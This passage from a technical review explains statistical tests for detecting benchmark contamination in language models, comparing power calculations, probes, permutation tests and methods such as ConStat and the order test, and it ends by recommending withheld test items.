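To reach 80% power at that level, the approximate number of items needed is

m = [2.486 / (α × e)]²

With α = 0.1 and e = 0.5, the formula gives about 2,500 items. Halving the contaminated fraction quadruples the number required. The formula assumes that the average for clean items is known. If it is estimated from n control items, 1/m + 1/n replaces 1/m, and the number of controls can limit the test's sensitivity. With 250 controls and e = 0.5, the test cannot reliably detect a contaminated fraction below about 31%, however many benchmark items there are.

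The formula failed when Shihab and colleagues used it to plan tests. They continued training small models on a random half of a text collection, so that seen and unseen items were comparable. They kept the nine combinations of model and text that passed their checks. The planned sample sizes should have given 80% power in each combination, but the actual power ranged from 1% to 74%. The planned samples typically had only about 60% of the items needed. The separation e was similar in the planning and test data, so it was not the main problem. Shihab and colleagues think the normal approximation is inaccurate for the small samples the formula gave, often a few dozen items or fewer, and that their permutation test is conservative, but they did not separate these causes. If they are right, the formula should do better for weak signals, which require hundreds or thousands of items.

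A planner that simulated the actual test did better than the formula. In eight of the nine cases it recommended a sample size, and the resulting power was 79% to 92%. In the ninth it returned none, while the formula had recommended 22 items, which gave a power of 1%.

Shihab and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the contaminated fraction that needs no assumption about the distribution of scores. The bound never rose above zero in their experiments. Certifying that 10% to 20% of a benchmark was contaminated would require roughly 3,500 to 79,000 items in each group.

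Behavioural tests can detect training on paraphrased or word-shuffled test items, most of which a search for shared n-grams would miss. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on four copies of 200 SQuAD items in different forms and compared it with a model that had continued training without them. The separation was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for items with shuffled words. For answers alone it was −0.01, no different from clean training.

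### Reading the model's internal state

Braun looks for familiarity in the model's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer updates as the model reads. Braun trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish suspect items from reference items using these numbers, then compares how its accuracy changes from layer to layer with a baseline from two groups of reference items, neither of which was in the training data.

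The null hypothesis is that the labels "suspect" and "reference" are interchangeable after accounting for differences in the text. Braun shuffles the labels, refits the probe and recalculates the statistic many times. Refitting matters because a probe adapts to its data. In simulations without contamination, a bootstrap that kept the fitted probe rejected the null in up to 8.7% of cases, while the permutation test rejected it in 2% to 2.5%.

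Shuffling cannot correct for a poor reference set. WikiMIA, a common test for methods that detect training data, contrasts Wikipedia text from before and after a cut-off date. A text-only classifier, with no access to the model, separated the two groups with an accuracy of 0.856, where 0.5 is chance. A probe that succeeds on this split may be recognising dates and topics, so Braun's procedure returns no verdict. For training and validation text from two parts of the Pile, the text-only classifier's accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52.

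Braun then tested models that Oren and colleagues had contaminated with randomly chosen PIQA items. One of four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075. But the baseline was an estimate, and it varied more than the null distribution did. Including this uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745. The apparent signal also came from the model with seven copies of each item, not the one with 50.

The order test had detected 50 copies of PIQA with a p-value below 10⁻³⁷. The probe's negative result is therefore a failure to detect known contamination.

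### What each test needs and can establish

| Test | Access needed | What a significant result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap against control text | The corpus and matched control text | The items share more text with the corpus than comparable new items do |
| ConTAM (Singh and colleagues) | The corpus and the model's result on each item | Accuracy differs between flagged and clean items |
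| Order test (Oren and colleagues) | Token probabilities and a randomly ordered benchmark | The model has learned the order of the benchmark file |
| ConStat (Dekoninck and colleagues) | Scores on two benchmarks for the model and reference models | The score is higher than the second benchmark predicts |
| Score-based audit (Shihab and colleagues) | Token probabilities and matched seen and clean items | The model treats some items as it treats text it has seen |
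| Residual-stream probe (Braun) | The model's activations and a comparable reference set | The model represents the two sets differently beyond their measured text differences |

The first two methods are the only ones that can identify the documents containing the shared text, and the only ones that need the training corpus, which most developers keep private. ConStat needs the least access and measures the advantage most directly, but it cannot identify which items leaked or how they reached the model.

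The limit that Shihab and colleagues derive does not apply to a direct search of the corpus, because it depends on seen and clean items producing overlapping ranges of outcomes. A clean, newly written question practically never has a 200-token exact match in the corpus, so one such match can establish a leak that a behavioural test would need thousands of items to detect. The match does not show whether the leak changed the model's score.

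Benchmark authors could make that question much easier to answer by withholding a random selection of items when they publish the rest, as Braun recommends. Suppose they publish 1,000 questions and withhold another 1,000, and a clean model would answer 60% of either set correctly. The difference between its two scores then has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect inflation if a model scored at least 3.6 points higher on the published half. Random assignment makes the two halves equally difficult on average, and the test requires no corpus, control text or reference model. The comparison works only while the withheld questions stay private.
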